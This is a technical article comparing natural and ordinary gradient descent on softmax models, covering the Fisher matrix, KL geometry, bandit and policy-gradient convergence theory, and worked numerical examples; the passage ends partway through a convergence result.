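# Natural gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent on softmax models: theory and practical evidence

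## What are a softmax, the Fisher matrix and a natural gradient?

Natural gradient descent is a method for training models that output probabilities. Like ordinary gradient descent, it changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in small steps that lower a measure of error. Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, while natural gradient descent measures it by how far the model's probabilities move. The difference matters for models that end in a softmax, the function that produces the probabilities in most image classifiers, in language models and in many programs that learn to make decisions. In these models, one parameter step can change the probabilities several hundred times as much as another step of the same length.

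### From scores to probabilities

A softmax takes a list of scores, one for each possible outcome, and returns a probability for each. The usual name for the scores is logits. The function exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier has to choose between cat, dog and fox, and its logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

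Distance in logits is a poor guide to how much a model's predictions have changed. If three logits all start at 0, adding 1 to the first raises its probability from 0.333 to 0.576. If they start at 8, 0 and 0, the same step raises it only from 0.9993 to 0.9998. Adding 1 to all three logits is a longer move than either, but it leaves every probability unchanged.

In small theoretical problems, the logits are the parameters, and training adjusts them directly. In a deep network, the parameters are the connection weights, often billions of them, and the network uses them to compute the logits from an input. The symbol θ stands for the parameters in both cases.

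### Two things to optimise: labels and rewards

A classifier learns from examples with correct labels. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p(y), where y is the correct label and p(y) is the probability the model gives it. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. Training lowers the average loss over all examples. Language models use the same loss, with the next word or word fragment as the label.

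In reinforcement learning, a program has no correct labels and must learn which actions earn high rewards by trying them. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The aim is to maximize the expected reward, so the steps go uphill instead of down. The simplest case is a bandit, which has one situation, several actions and, in the version used for most of the theory, a fixed reward for each action. If the policy π chooses action a with probability π(a), and r(a) is the reward for that action, the expected reward is Σ π(a) r(a).

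Ordinary gradient ascent can have trouble even on a bandit problem. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a bandit with three actions worth 5, 4 and 4. If the policy chooses the best action with probability 0.002 and the others with probabilities 0.498 and 0.5, the expected reward is 4.002, almost a full point below the maximum. Yet the gradient with respect to the logits has a length of only about 0.0024. Each entry of the gradient is an action's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. The best action's entry is tiny because its probability is tiny, and the other two entries are tiny because those actions' rewards are so close to the expected reward. A small gradient normally suggests that little remains to be gained, but it doesn't in this case.

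Most decision problems have more than one situation. The standard formal model, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, set out in full, has a finite set of states. In each state s the program picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under the current policy, and it can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the program takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

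A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in a given state. In a bandit, it is the action's reward minus the expected reward.

### Measuring a change in probabilities

The usual measure of how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

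The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value. For instance, raising the first of three zero logits by 3 gives a divergence of 1.00 from the old distribution to the new one and 0.73 in the other direction.

Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that training on cross-entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model distribution, with the observed labels used in place of the unknown true distribution. Natural gradient descent also uses KL divergence to compare the model before a step with the model after it.

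For small steps there is a shortcut, and it runs through the Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix:

F = E[∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ]

Here ∇log p(y) is the vector of derivatives of the log-probability of outcome y with respect to the parameters, and the average is over outcomes y drawn from the model's own probabilities. It does not use the observed labels, and practical implementations often get this wrong. The matrix is also averaged over inputs for a classifier and over states for a policy.

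The link to KL divergence takes a few lines of calculus. Let d be a small change in the parameters, and expand the new log-probability to second order:

log p_new(y) ≈ log p(y) + dᵀ∇log p(y) + ½ dᵀH(y)d

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y). Average over outcomes from the old model. The middle term vanishes, because E[∇log p] = Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. Differentiating that identity once more shows that E[H] = −F. What remains is

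KL(p‖p_new) ≈ ½ dᵀFd

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) proves the same formula in its appendix. KL divergence is asymmetric, but swapping its arguments doesn't change the quadratic term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out.

For example, three equal logits give each outcome a probability of 1/3. The derivative of log p(y) with respect to the first logit is 2/3 if the first outcome occurs (probability 1/3) and −1/3 if it does not (probability 2/3). The average of the squares is 2/9, which is the first diagonal entry of F. If the first logit rises by 0.1, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 2/9 = 0.00111. The exact divergence is 0.00112 in one direction and 0.00113 in the other.

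### The steepest direction

The direction of steepest descent is the one that reduces the loss most for a given length of step, so it depends on how we measure length. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) gives the general form. If a positive definite matrix A defines the squared length of a step d as dᵀAd, the direction of steepest descent is the negative of the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of A. Ordinary gradient descent is the case where A is the identity matrix, so a one-unit change in any parameter has the same length.

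The natural gradient is what comes out when KL divergence sets the length. Write g for the ordinary gradient of the loss. A small step d changes the loss by about gᵀd, and changes the model's distribution by about ½ dᵀFd. The task is to make gᵀd as negative as possible while holding ½ dᵀFd at some small fixed value. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for optimising under a constraint, the condition for the best step is

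g + λFd = 0, and therefore d = −(1/λ) F⁻¹g

The size of the KL allowance affects only λ, which is to say the length of the step. The direction is always −F⁻¹g. The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient, and the update with learning rate α is

θ ← θ − α F⁻¹g

with a plus sign when the aim is to raise a reward.

When the logits of a softmax are the parameters, F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and the KL length in that direction is zero. The natural gradient then uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts F in the directions that change the probabilities and ignores the rest. Martens shows that the natural gradient remains well defined when F is singular, as the shortest of the equally good steps, provided that g and F come from the same data and each prediction's own Fisher matrix is invertible. With a softmax that last matrix is singular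 too, but the same construction works because the gradient of log p has no component in the direction that shifts all logits equally.

The derivation shows which infinitesimal step lowers the loss most per unit of KL divergence, but this doesn't prove that natural gradient descent trains a model faster. Someone training a model has no particular reason to limit KL divergence. Martens makes this objection and prefers another justification, based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian describes how the slope changes along a step, so a method that uses it can take larger steps in directions where the loss curves less. For cross-entropy, F is what the Hessian would be on average if the labels were drawn from the model instead of the data. On this view, natural gradient descent is an approximate second-order method, and any speedup comes from a better local approximation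 of the loss.

### The choice of coordinates, and where it stops not mattering

The geometry implies that, at least in the ideal case, the natural gradient does not depend on how the model is parameterized. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) gives the example of a regression line whose slope θ is rewritten as 2μ. The set of possible lines is the same, but the gradient with respect to μ is twice as large, and each unit of μ changes the slope by two. An ordinary gradient step at the same learning rate therefore changes the slope four times as much. The Fisher matrix for μ is also four times the one for θ, so dividing by it cancels the difference exactly.

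In general, let θ be a smooth, invertible function of new parameters γ, with J the matrix of its derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient g becomes Jᵀg and the Fisher matrix F becomes JᵀFJ. The natural gradient step in γ is then −α(JᵀFJ)⁻¹Jᵀg = −αJ⁻¹F⁻¹g. Converting this step back to θ multiplies it by J, which gives −αF⁻¹g, the same step as in the original parameters. Ordinary gradient descent in γ instead gives the step −αJJᵀg in θ, which still depends on J.

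A softmax distribution can be described by its logits or directly by its probabilities. *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence* (Datar and Ay, 2025) derives the gradients for both descriptions. We can apply its formulas to a case with two outcomes, where the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the target is 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent on the log-odds (the difference between the two logits) raises the probability at a rate of 0.0049 per unit of learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent on the probability itself raises it at a rate of 49.5, about ten thousand times faster, even though the loss and the starting distribution are the same. The natural gradient gives a rate of 0.49 in both descriptions, which equals the remaining distance to the target.

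Those figures are instantaneous speeds, but an optimiser takes steps of finite size. Each step is a straight line in whichever parameters the programmer chose, and the conversion between θ and γ is usually curved, so steps taken in θ and in γ generally end at different models. Martens bounds this difference by the error of a linear approximation to the conversion. The difference vanishes only if the conversion is affine (a linear map plus a constant) or in the limit of infinitely small steps.

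This matters more when the step is larger. In the example with two outcomes, a learning rate of 0.001 moves the probability from 0.01 to 0.01050 if the step is taken in the log-odds and to 0.01049 if it is taken in the probability, which is almost no difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step in the log-odds reaches 0.59, which overshoots the target, while the step in the probability reaches 0.059. The ideal smooth path would have reached 0.057. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* reports the same effect in an experiment that fitted a Gamma distribution, a two-parameter distribution for positive quantities, written in four different ways. The plain natural gradient update produced a different learning curve for each, and solving for the smooth path exactly made the four curves coincide.

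Martens shows that a family of matrices, including the Fisher matrix F but not the Hessian, transforms in the way invariance requires. So invariance alone cannot be the reason to choose F over the others in that family.

### Where the method came from

In 1945 the statistician C. R. Rao observed that the Fisher matrix defines a consistent notion of length on a family of distributions (Mishra, Kumar and Wong, 2023, *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist*). Amari used it to build a learning rule for neural networks in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996). That paper defines the natural gradient, derives it as the steepest direction, and cites a result from information geometry that the Fisher matrix is, up to a constant factor, the only metric on a family of distributions that meets the field's invariance requirements. The usual reference is Amari's longer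 account, *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998). It also proves that natural gradient learning from one example at a time can, in the long run, match the accuracy of learning from all the examples at once, and suggests that the method might shorten or remove the long plateaus in neural network training.

In *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), Kakade applied the natural gradient to policies. He objected to the ordinary gradient partly because its units don't match those of the parameters. If a parameter is in metres, its gradient is in reward per metre, so adding them makes no sense. A policy has a separate distribution over actions in every state, so he computed a Fisher matrix for each state and averaged them, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it.

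Kakade did not think the result was fully invariant. In a small control problem, rescaling the parameters changed his learning curves, which he attributed to the weighting by states. But the visiting frequencies depend on the policy and not on the parameters that describe it, so by the algebra above, the averaged matrix still transforms as JᵀFJ. A more likely cause is the small multiple of the identity matrix that he added at every step to keep F invertible, because its effect depends on the parameters' units. According to Peters, later work showed that Kakade's averaged matrix gives the true natural policy gradient.

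## What does the natural gradient change in a softmax update?

When the logits are the parameters, the Fisher matrix has a simple formula, so we can calculate the new probabilities from the gradient by hand. The natural gradient removes one factor from the ordinary update, and that factor is small whenever the model is nearly certain. How much this helps depends on the objective. Ordinary gradient ascent on rewards is very slow to learn a good action that the policy rarely chooses, whereas ordinary training on labels is slow mainly once the model already favours the right answer.

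### The Fisher matrix in logits

The log-probability of outcome y is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are e_y − p, where p is the vector of probabilities and e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher matrix is the average of (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ over outcomes drawn from the model. Since e_y averages to p, and e_y e_yᵀ averages to a diagonal matrix with p on the diagonal,

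F = H(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

For the classifier with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, the diagonal entries are 0.223, 0.185 and 0.082. The entry that links cat and dog is −0.163.

Multiplying out dᵀH(p)d gives Σ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σ pᵢdᵢ)², which is the variance of the logit changes when outcome i has weight pᵢ. The KL divergence produced by a small step is therefore about half this variance. Raising a logit by a given small amount produces about 250 times as much KL divergence when its outcome has probability 0.5 as when it has probability 0.001. A method that measures steps by KL divergence can therefore move the logits of improbable outcomes a long way.

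The same matrix, H(p), is also the Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, so a small logit change d moves the probabilities by H(p)d. Mei and colleagues build their analysis of softmax policies on this fact. H(p) is also the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. If q is the target distribution, the gradient is p − q, and differentiating again gives H(p) for any target. For cross-entropy with free logits, natural gradient descent is therefore the same as Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian. This equivalence does not hold for expected reward, which Mei and colleagues show need not be a concave function of the logits. Its Hessian can have eigenvalues of either sign, while H(p) never has a negative one.

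The variance formula confirms that H(p) is singular along the all-ones direction and, if every probability is positive, along no other. The entries of the logit gradient g sum to zero, so the equation H(p)x = g has solutions, and any two differ only by a constant added to all logits. The pseudo-inverse picks the solution whose entries sum to zero, but all solutions produce the same probabilities.

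Hensman, Rattray and Lawrence (2014), in *Fast nonparametric clustering of structured time-series*, point out that one solution is to divide each entry of the gradient by its own probability, which requires no matrix operations. Multiplying H(p) by the vector with entries gᵢ/pᵢ gives g minus p times the sum of g's entries. That sum is zero, so the product is g. Hensman et al. clustered genes by how their activity changes over time, using a softmax over clusters for each gene. Many of the probabilities were close to zero, so dividing by them was numerically risky. Instead, they took the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability and subtracted the probability-weighted average of these derivatives. This gives the same natural gradient with about as much computation as the ordinary gradient. The shortcut requires every softmax to have its own logits, so it does not apply to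 a deep network, where all inputs share the same weights.

The two methods are easiest to compare in general using gradient flows, the smooth paths that training follows in the limit of very small steps. Time on a path is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For a loss with logit gradient g, ordinary descent moves the logits at rate −g, so the probabilities move at rate −H(p)g. Natural gradient descent moves the logits at rate −H(p)⁺g, where H(p)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H(p), so the probabilities move at rate −H(p)H(p)⁺g, which equals −g.

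With two outcomes of probability p and 1 − p, the only nonzero eigenvalue of H(p) is 2p(1 − p), and the ordinary flow is the natural flow slowed by that factor. The factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.002 when p is 0.001. The methods differ only in speed here because there is only one direction of movement, but with three or more outcomes they can also move in different directions.

### Raising a reward

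In a bandit with policy π and reward vector r, the ordinary gradient of the expected reward is H(π)r. Its entries are π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the expected reward. In the earlier bandit with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, the factor π(a) reduced the best action's entry to about 0.002. Dividing each entry by its action's probability gives a natural gradient of 0.998, −0.002 and −0.002, so the best action's logit no longer rises slowly when the policy rarely chooses that action.

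The natural gradient in a bandit is r(a) − r̄ for each action, and since r̄ is the same for all actions we can drop it. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, write the update in its shortest form: add the learning rate η times the reward vector to the logits. In terms of probabilities, this is

π_new(a) = π(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. As Agarwal and colleagues note, this is the classical multiplicative weights rule from online learning, a field that studies repeated decisions against a changing or hostile environment. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and η is 0.5, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by 1.65, whether those odds are a thousand to one against it or even.

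The rule can also be derived without assuming small steps. Mei, Dai and colleagues observe that it is identical to mirror descent with KL divergence, which at each step picks the policy that maximizes η times the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one. In a bandit, a natural gradient step of any size in the logits therefore solves this maximization exactly. The same step taken directly in the probabilities would multiply each one by 1 + η(r(a) − r̄), which can turn negative when η is large.

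Policies with many states have a second small factor. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. The ordinary gradient for action a in that state is

d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

so a useful action in a rarely visited state suffers twice. The part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to state s is d(s) times H for that state's action probabilities, so the natural gradient cancels both factors. Agarwal and colleagues prove that what remains is a logit change of ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ), with no trace of how often the policy visits the state. If two states have the same action probabilities and advantages, but the policy spends a thousand times as long in one of them, ordinary ascent moves the logits of the neglected state a thousand times more slowly. The natural update moves both equally. The result assumes that the policy can reach every state and that the advantages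 are known exactly.

For small steps, multiplicative weights follows a smooth path given by

π′(a) = π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. Biologists know this as the replicator equation. In their version, π(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a and r(a) is that type's fitness, so types that are fitter than average grow at the expense of the rest. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives the equation as the gradient of mean fitness under the Fisher metric. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) gives a general form of a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, from which it follows that with fixed fitnesses the mean rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness. In a bandit, the expected reward under the natural flow rises at the rate Σ π(a)(r(a) − r̄)². Under the ordinary flow, the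 rate is the squared length of the gradient, Σ π(a)²(r(a) − r̄)². The second expression has an extra factor of π(a) in every term.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the weakness of ordinary softmax policy gradients to this extra factor. The simplest case shows its size. Take two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The natural flow is the replicator equation, and the ordinary flow is slower by the factor 2p(1 − p):

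natural: p′ = p(1 − p)

ordinary: p′ = 2p²(1 − p)²

Both equations have exact solutions in terms of the log-odds x = log[p/(1 − p)]. Under the natural flow, x rises at a constant rate of 1. Under the ordinary flow, the time x takes to rise from one value to another equals the increase in the sum x + sinh x, where sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5, which raises x from −6.9 to 0, takes 6.9 units of time under the natural flow and 506 under the ordinary flow.

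The gap between the two flows' times widens quickly as the starting probability p falls. From one in a million, the natural flow needs 13.8 units of time and the ordinary flow about 500,000. The natural flow's time grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the ordinary flow's time grows in proportion to 1/p.

The ordinary flow is also slow near 1. By symmetry, it takes another 506 units of time to get from 0.5 to 0.999, and its remaining error after a long time t is about 1/(2t). *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) studies the same differential equation for any number of actions and bounds the reward lost during learning.

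### When the best action changes

A policy can easily end up giving the better of two actions a probability of 0.001 if the other action was better before the rewards changed, though it is unlikely to start that way. The figures of 506 and 6.9 can therefore be read as the time each method takes to adapt to the change.

Hennes and colleagues tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 if both coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner saw the rewards of both choices after every round. They measured regret, the total reward of the best single choice in hindsight minus the learner's expected total reward. Multiplicative weights, which they call Hedge, had almost the same regret however long the game lasted. The regret of ordinary softmax policy gradient grew roughly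 with the square root of the number of rounds, even though they tuned its step size for each game length.

They then gave the learner a useless third option, forfeiting the round, which always lost 1. This left the regret of multiplicative weights unchanged, but made the regret of the ordinary gradient grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They explain that after the switch, the ordinary gradient raises the logit for tails slowly because tails has a tiny probability. Heads now loses every round, but it has nearly all the probability, so its reward is almost equal to the average and its logit falls slowly too. The logit for forfeiting hardly moves. Under multiplicative weights, heads and forfeiting now earn the same reward, so their logits fall together and tails overtakes both.

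Reading 506 against 6.9 as a difference in adaptability assumes that both methods start from the same policy. Suppose instead that both start at even odds and train for T units of time with one action better by 1, and that the rewards are then swapped. The speed of each flow depends only on the current probabilities and is the same in both directions, so each flow retraces its path and returns to even odds after exactly another T units. The natural flow recovers faster from any given probability, but it also drives the worse action to a far lower probability before the swap, about e⁻⁵⁰⁶ after 506 units of training.

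The result for matching pennies is consistent with this. In a game of 100 rounds, multiplicative weights does not give tails the higher probability until about round 80. Its regret is small because the gains of the first 40 rounds offset the losses of the next 40, and always playing tails would have done no better overall.

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the delay in an experiment that ran three learning rules on rock-paper-scissors and changed the payoffs every 3,000 iterations. Multiplicative weights and another version of the replicator equation slowed down sharply after a change, because the payoffs they had accumulated still favoured the old solution. The third rule, Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics from game theory, adjusted quickly. The natural gradient is a clear improvement for a policy that starts out too confident, for instance because another method trained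 it earlier. But if the natural gradient has itself spent a long time learning the old rewards, it can take just as long to unlearn them.

### Fitting labels

With cross-entropy, the logit gradient is p − q, and the general rule for natural flows gives

p′ = q − p

Every probability moves straight towards its target, and the distance that remains shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. The ordinary flow is p′ = H(p)(q − p). For two classes with a certain label, so that the target for the correct class is 1, the two flows are

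natural: p′ = 1 − p

ordinary: p′ = 2p(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the correct class. The ordinary flow again leaves an error of about 1/(2t) after a long time. Its start is very different from the reward case, as the times for each stretch show.

| Objective | Stretch | Ordinary flow | Natural flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap of 1 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 506 | 6.9 |
| Reward gap of 1 | 0.5 to 0.99 | 54 | 4.6 |
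| Cross-entropy, certain label | 0.001 to 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy, certain label | 0.5 to 0.99 | 51 | 3.9 |

A badly wrong classifier recovers quickly under the ordinary gradient because the cross-entropy gradient, p − q, is largest when the prediction is worst. The softmax introduces a small factor of H when it converts a change in logits into a change in probabilities, and the large error partly makes up for it. The reward gradient H(π)r already contains one such factor, so the resulting change in probabilities contains two.

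The pattern holds for larger outputs. If a softmax over 50,000 words starts from equal logits and always sees the same correct word, the ordinary flow takes about 12 units of time to bring that word's probability to 0.5 and a further 103 to reach 0.99. The natural flow takes 0.7 and 3.9 for the same two stages. In both examples, the natural gradient saves most of this time after the correct answer is already the most probable one, when further training lowers the loss but doesn't improve accuracy on that example.

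The 1/(2t) tail occurs only when the label is certain. If the target gives every outcome nonzero probability, the ordinary flow also converges exponentially, at a rate set by the eigenvalues of H(q). For a two-class target of 0.9 and 0.1, the error eventually shrinks as e^(−0.18t), compared with e⁻ᵗ for the natural flow. For a target of 0.5 and 0.5, it shrinks as e^(−0.5t), and doubling the ordinary flow's learning rate would remove the difference.

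Datar and Ay prove that, for all such targets, the KL divergence falls at an exponential rate of 2 under the natural flow and at a rate below 2 under the ordinary flow on logits. In one of their simulations with three outcomes, the measured rates were 2.04 and 0.475, respectively. In this setting, the gain can be large or small depending on how close the target is to certainty.

In real training, where steps are finite, the natural gradient on cross-entropy has a serious weakness. It divides the gradient by the probabilities, so each logit changes by the learning rate times qᵢ/pᵢ, up to a shared constant. When the label is certain, the correct logit rises relative to the others by the learning rate divided by the correct class's probability. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one has probability 0.001, and the learning rate is 1. One step then changes the difference between the logits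 by 1,000, whereas the ordinary gradient would change it by about 2.

After that step, the model is practically certain of the label. If the next example has the same input but the other label, its loss is about 993, and its natural gradient step is about e⁹⁹³, which is too large for double precision. A natural step with a learning rate of 1, taken in the probabilities, would land exactly on the target, so the direction is not the problem. The problem comes from following a straight line in the logits, where the path to the target is strongly curved.

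A smaller learning rate prevents the explosion but slows learning. The rate has to be 0.001 to keep the first change in the logit difference to 1. At that fixed rate, the natural gradient takes nearly 700 steps to reach even odds from p = 0.001, while the ordinary gradient with a learning rate of 1 takes four. Practical versions therefore limit the step by other means, such as damping. This problem does not arise with exact rewards, because a step then changes the difference between two logits by only η times the difference between their rewards.

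### Three actions, and what counts as a fair comparison

In a three-action example from Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so it almost always picks the worst action. With a learning rate of 2/5, ordinary gradient ascent first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

At the first step, the expected reward is 0.149, and the rewards of the first two actions exceed it by 0.851 and 0.751. Multiplying these differences by the actions' probabilities gives gradient entries of 0.0085 and 0.0376. The second action's logit rises 4.4 times as fast as the best action's, only because the policy already chooses it five times as often. As the policy shifts toward the second action, the expected reward approaches 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1 better than average, and its probability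 is also small.

A smooth flow approximates the run well. The best action's probability rises briefly to about 0.03 as the worst action becomes less likely, then falls to about 0.004 after about 2,000 steps. It overtakes the second action's probability at around step 7,500.

The path of multiplicative weights can be calculated without simulation. Each step multiplies the odds of the best action against the second by exp(0.4 × 0.1), or 1.041. These odds start at one to five, so the two actions become equally probable after about 40 steps, and the best action reaches a probability of 0.99 after about 155. The second action leads for a while, with a probability of 0.68 at step 20, but its odds against the best action fall at every step.

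The speed of ordinary ascent depends heavily on the starting point. When Mei and colleagues swapped the first two initial probabilities, so that the best action started at 0.05 and the second at 0.01, ordinary ascent was already close to the optimum after 100 steps. By the flow approximation, it reaches 0.99 in a little under 300 steps, while multiplicative weights takes 75. Switching methods therefore saves about 200 steps from this starting point, compared with thousands from the original one.

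Both methods used a learning rate of 2/5 in these comparisons, but using the same rate does not make the comparison fair. Mei and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected reward changes by at most 5/2 per unit of distance in the logits, so a rate of 2/5 is small enough to guarantee that ordinary ascent makes progress. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that the natural update converges in a bandit with exact rewards for any positive learning rate. At a rate of 4, the best action matches the leading action's probability after about four steps. At a rate of 40, it has a probability of 0.92 after one step. As the rate grows without bound, the update amounts to selecting the action with the largest reward, which anyone who knows the exact rewards could do without training. The number of steps in an exact bandit is therefore a poor measure of how much work the natural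 gradient saves.

At the same learning rate, the two methods also take steps of very different sizes. By the variance formula, the first natural step in the example moves the policy about 105 times as far in KL divergence as the first ordinary step. Ordinary ascent would need a learning rate of about 4.1, roughly ten times larger, to match it. If that cut the number of steps by a factor of ten, ordinary ascent would still need over 700 steps to escape. Matching the step sizes throughout would require changing the learning rate during training, which would be a different method from ordinary ascent at a fixed rate.

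Times on a smooth path are also an unreliable basis for comparison, because they depend on the units of the parameters. If we write each logit as ten times a new parameter, the ordinary flow becomes 100 times faster, and its time from p = 0.001 to even odds falls from 506 units to about 5, less than the natural flow's 6.9. But ordinary gradient descent still takes the same number of steps, because the largest safe step for the new parameters is 100 times smaller. Datar and Ay prove a general version of this for cross-entropy with targets that give every outcome a positive probability. A change of coordinates can give the ordinary flow any exponential rate near the target, while the natural flow keeps its rate of 2.

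Two differences between ordinary and natural gradient descent remain at any constant learning rate. In the two-action problem, the time to reach even odds grows as 1/p under the ordinary flow and as log(1/p) under the natural flow, so no single learning rate can compensate for every starting point. In the three-action problem, a larger learning rate lengthens the first ordinary step but does not change its direction, so the second-best action's logit still rises 4.4 times as much as the best action's.

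## When does the natural gradient provably converge faster?

When gradients are exact, natural policy gradient provably converges faster than ordinary softmax policy gradient, and much faster on some problems. The proofs cover policies stored as a table, with a separate logit for every action in every state. Similar proofs cover policies built on fixed features, but they leave an error that more steps cannot remove. For deep networks, the simplest argument assumes squared error and fails for a softmax trained on labels that assign probability 1 to a single class.

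The theorems on policies bound the shortfall δ, which is the best achievable value minus the current policy's value. If δ shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, halving δ requires doubling t. Under linear convergence, each halving takes the same number of additional steps. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies t by 1,000 at the 1/t rate, while under linear convergence it adds only the steps needed for about ten halvings.

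### Ordinary gradient ascent in a bandit

Agarwal and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient ascent eventually converges to the best policy, provided that the learning rate is small enough and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. This was not obvious, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the logits, and a softmax reaches a probability of exactly 1 only in the limit of infinite logits. Agarwal and colleagues gave no rate, and conjectured that the time to converge could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

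Mei and colleagues found the rate. For a bandit with best action a*, their proof starts from an inequality:

length of the gradient ≥ π(a*) δ

This bound follows from the formula for the gradient. The entry for the best action is π(a*) times δ, the difference between that action's reward and the expected reward, and a vector is at least as long as any of its entries. The bound is a Łojasiewicz inequality, a type that rules out a vanishing gradient at a policy that could still improve. It weakens as the best action becomes less probable, and the earlier bandit with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 shows that no better proof could remove this dependence.

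The rest takes two lines. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, each step raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient, so δ falls by at least π(a*)²δ²/5. If c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training, 1/δ therefore grows by at least c²/5 per step, which gives

δ ≤ 5/(c²t)

The constant c is positive because the best action's probability is never zero and tends to 1. If training starts from equal probabilities for K actions, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. For other starting points, there is no general formula for c.

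The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best action's probability fell to about 0.004, so the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 only after about six million steps. The actual run reached that shortfall after about 7,500 steps. The proof treats every step as if the best action were at its lowest probability, which is true for only part of the run.

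The 1/t rate itself is real, however. Let Δ be the gap between the best reward and the second-best. Mei and colleagues prove that, for learning rates up to 1 and large enough t,

δ ≥ Δ²/(6t)

This is because the gradient's length is at most √2/Δ times δ. With a bounded step size, each step can therefore raise the reward by at most a constant multiple of δ², so progress slows faster than the shortfall shrinks. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and equal starting probabilities, the lower bound is 0.17/t and the upper bound is 20/t. The smooth flow from the previous section gives 1.25/t at a learning rate of 2/5.

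Mei and colleagues extend both bounds to problems with many states. The upper bound is still proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is now the lowest probability of the best action in any state. It also has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a trillion for γ = 0.99, and factors that depend on the number of states and how well the starting distribution covers them. The bound requires every state to be a possible starting point. Mei and colleagues give an example without this condition in which training never visits some states, so the logits for those states have zero gradient and never improve.

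### A chain that takes astronomically long

The bound for many states hides its most important quantity, c, which depends on the whole course of training. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem in which ordinary gradient ascent is extremely slow even from a fair start. Every action begins with equal probability, every state is equally likely as a starting point, and the gradients are exact. For a learning rate η and S states, the average shortfall stays above 0.07 for at least

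(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) steps

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the best policy earns between about 2/3 and 1 from every important state, so a shortfall of 0.07 is a modest target.

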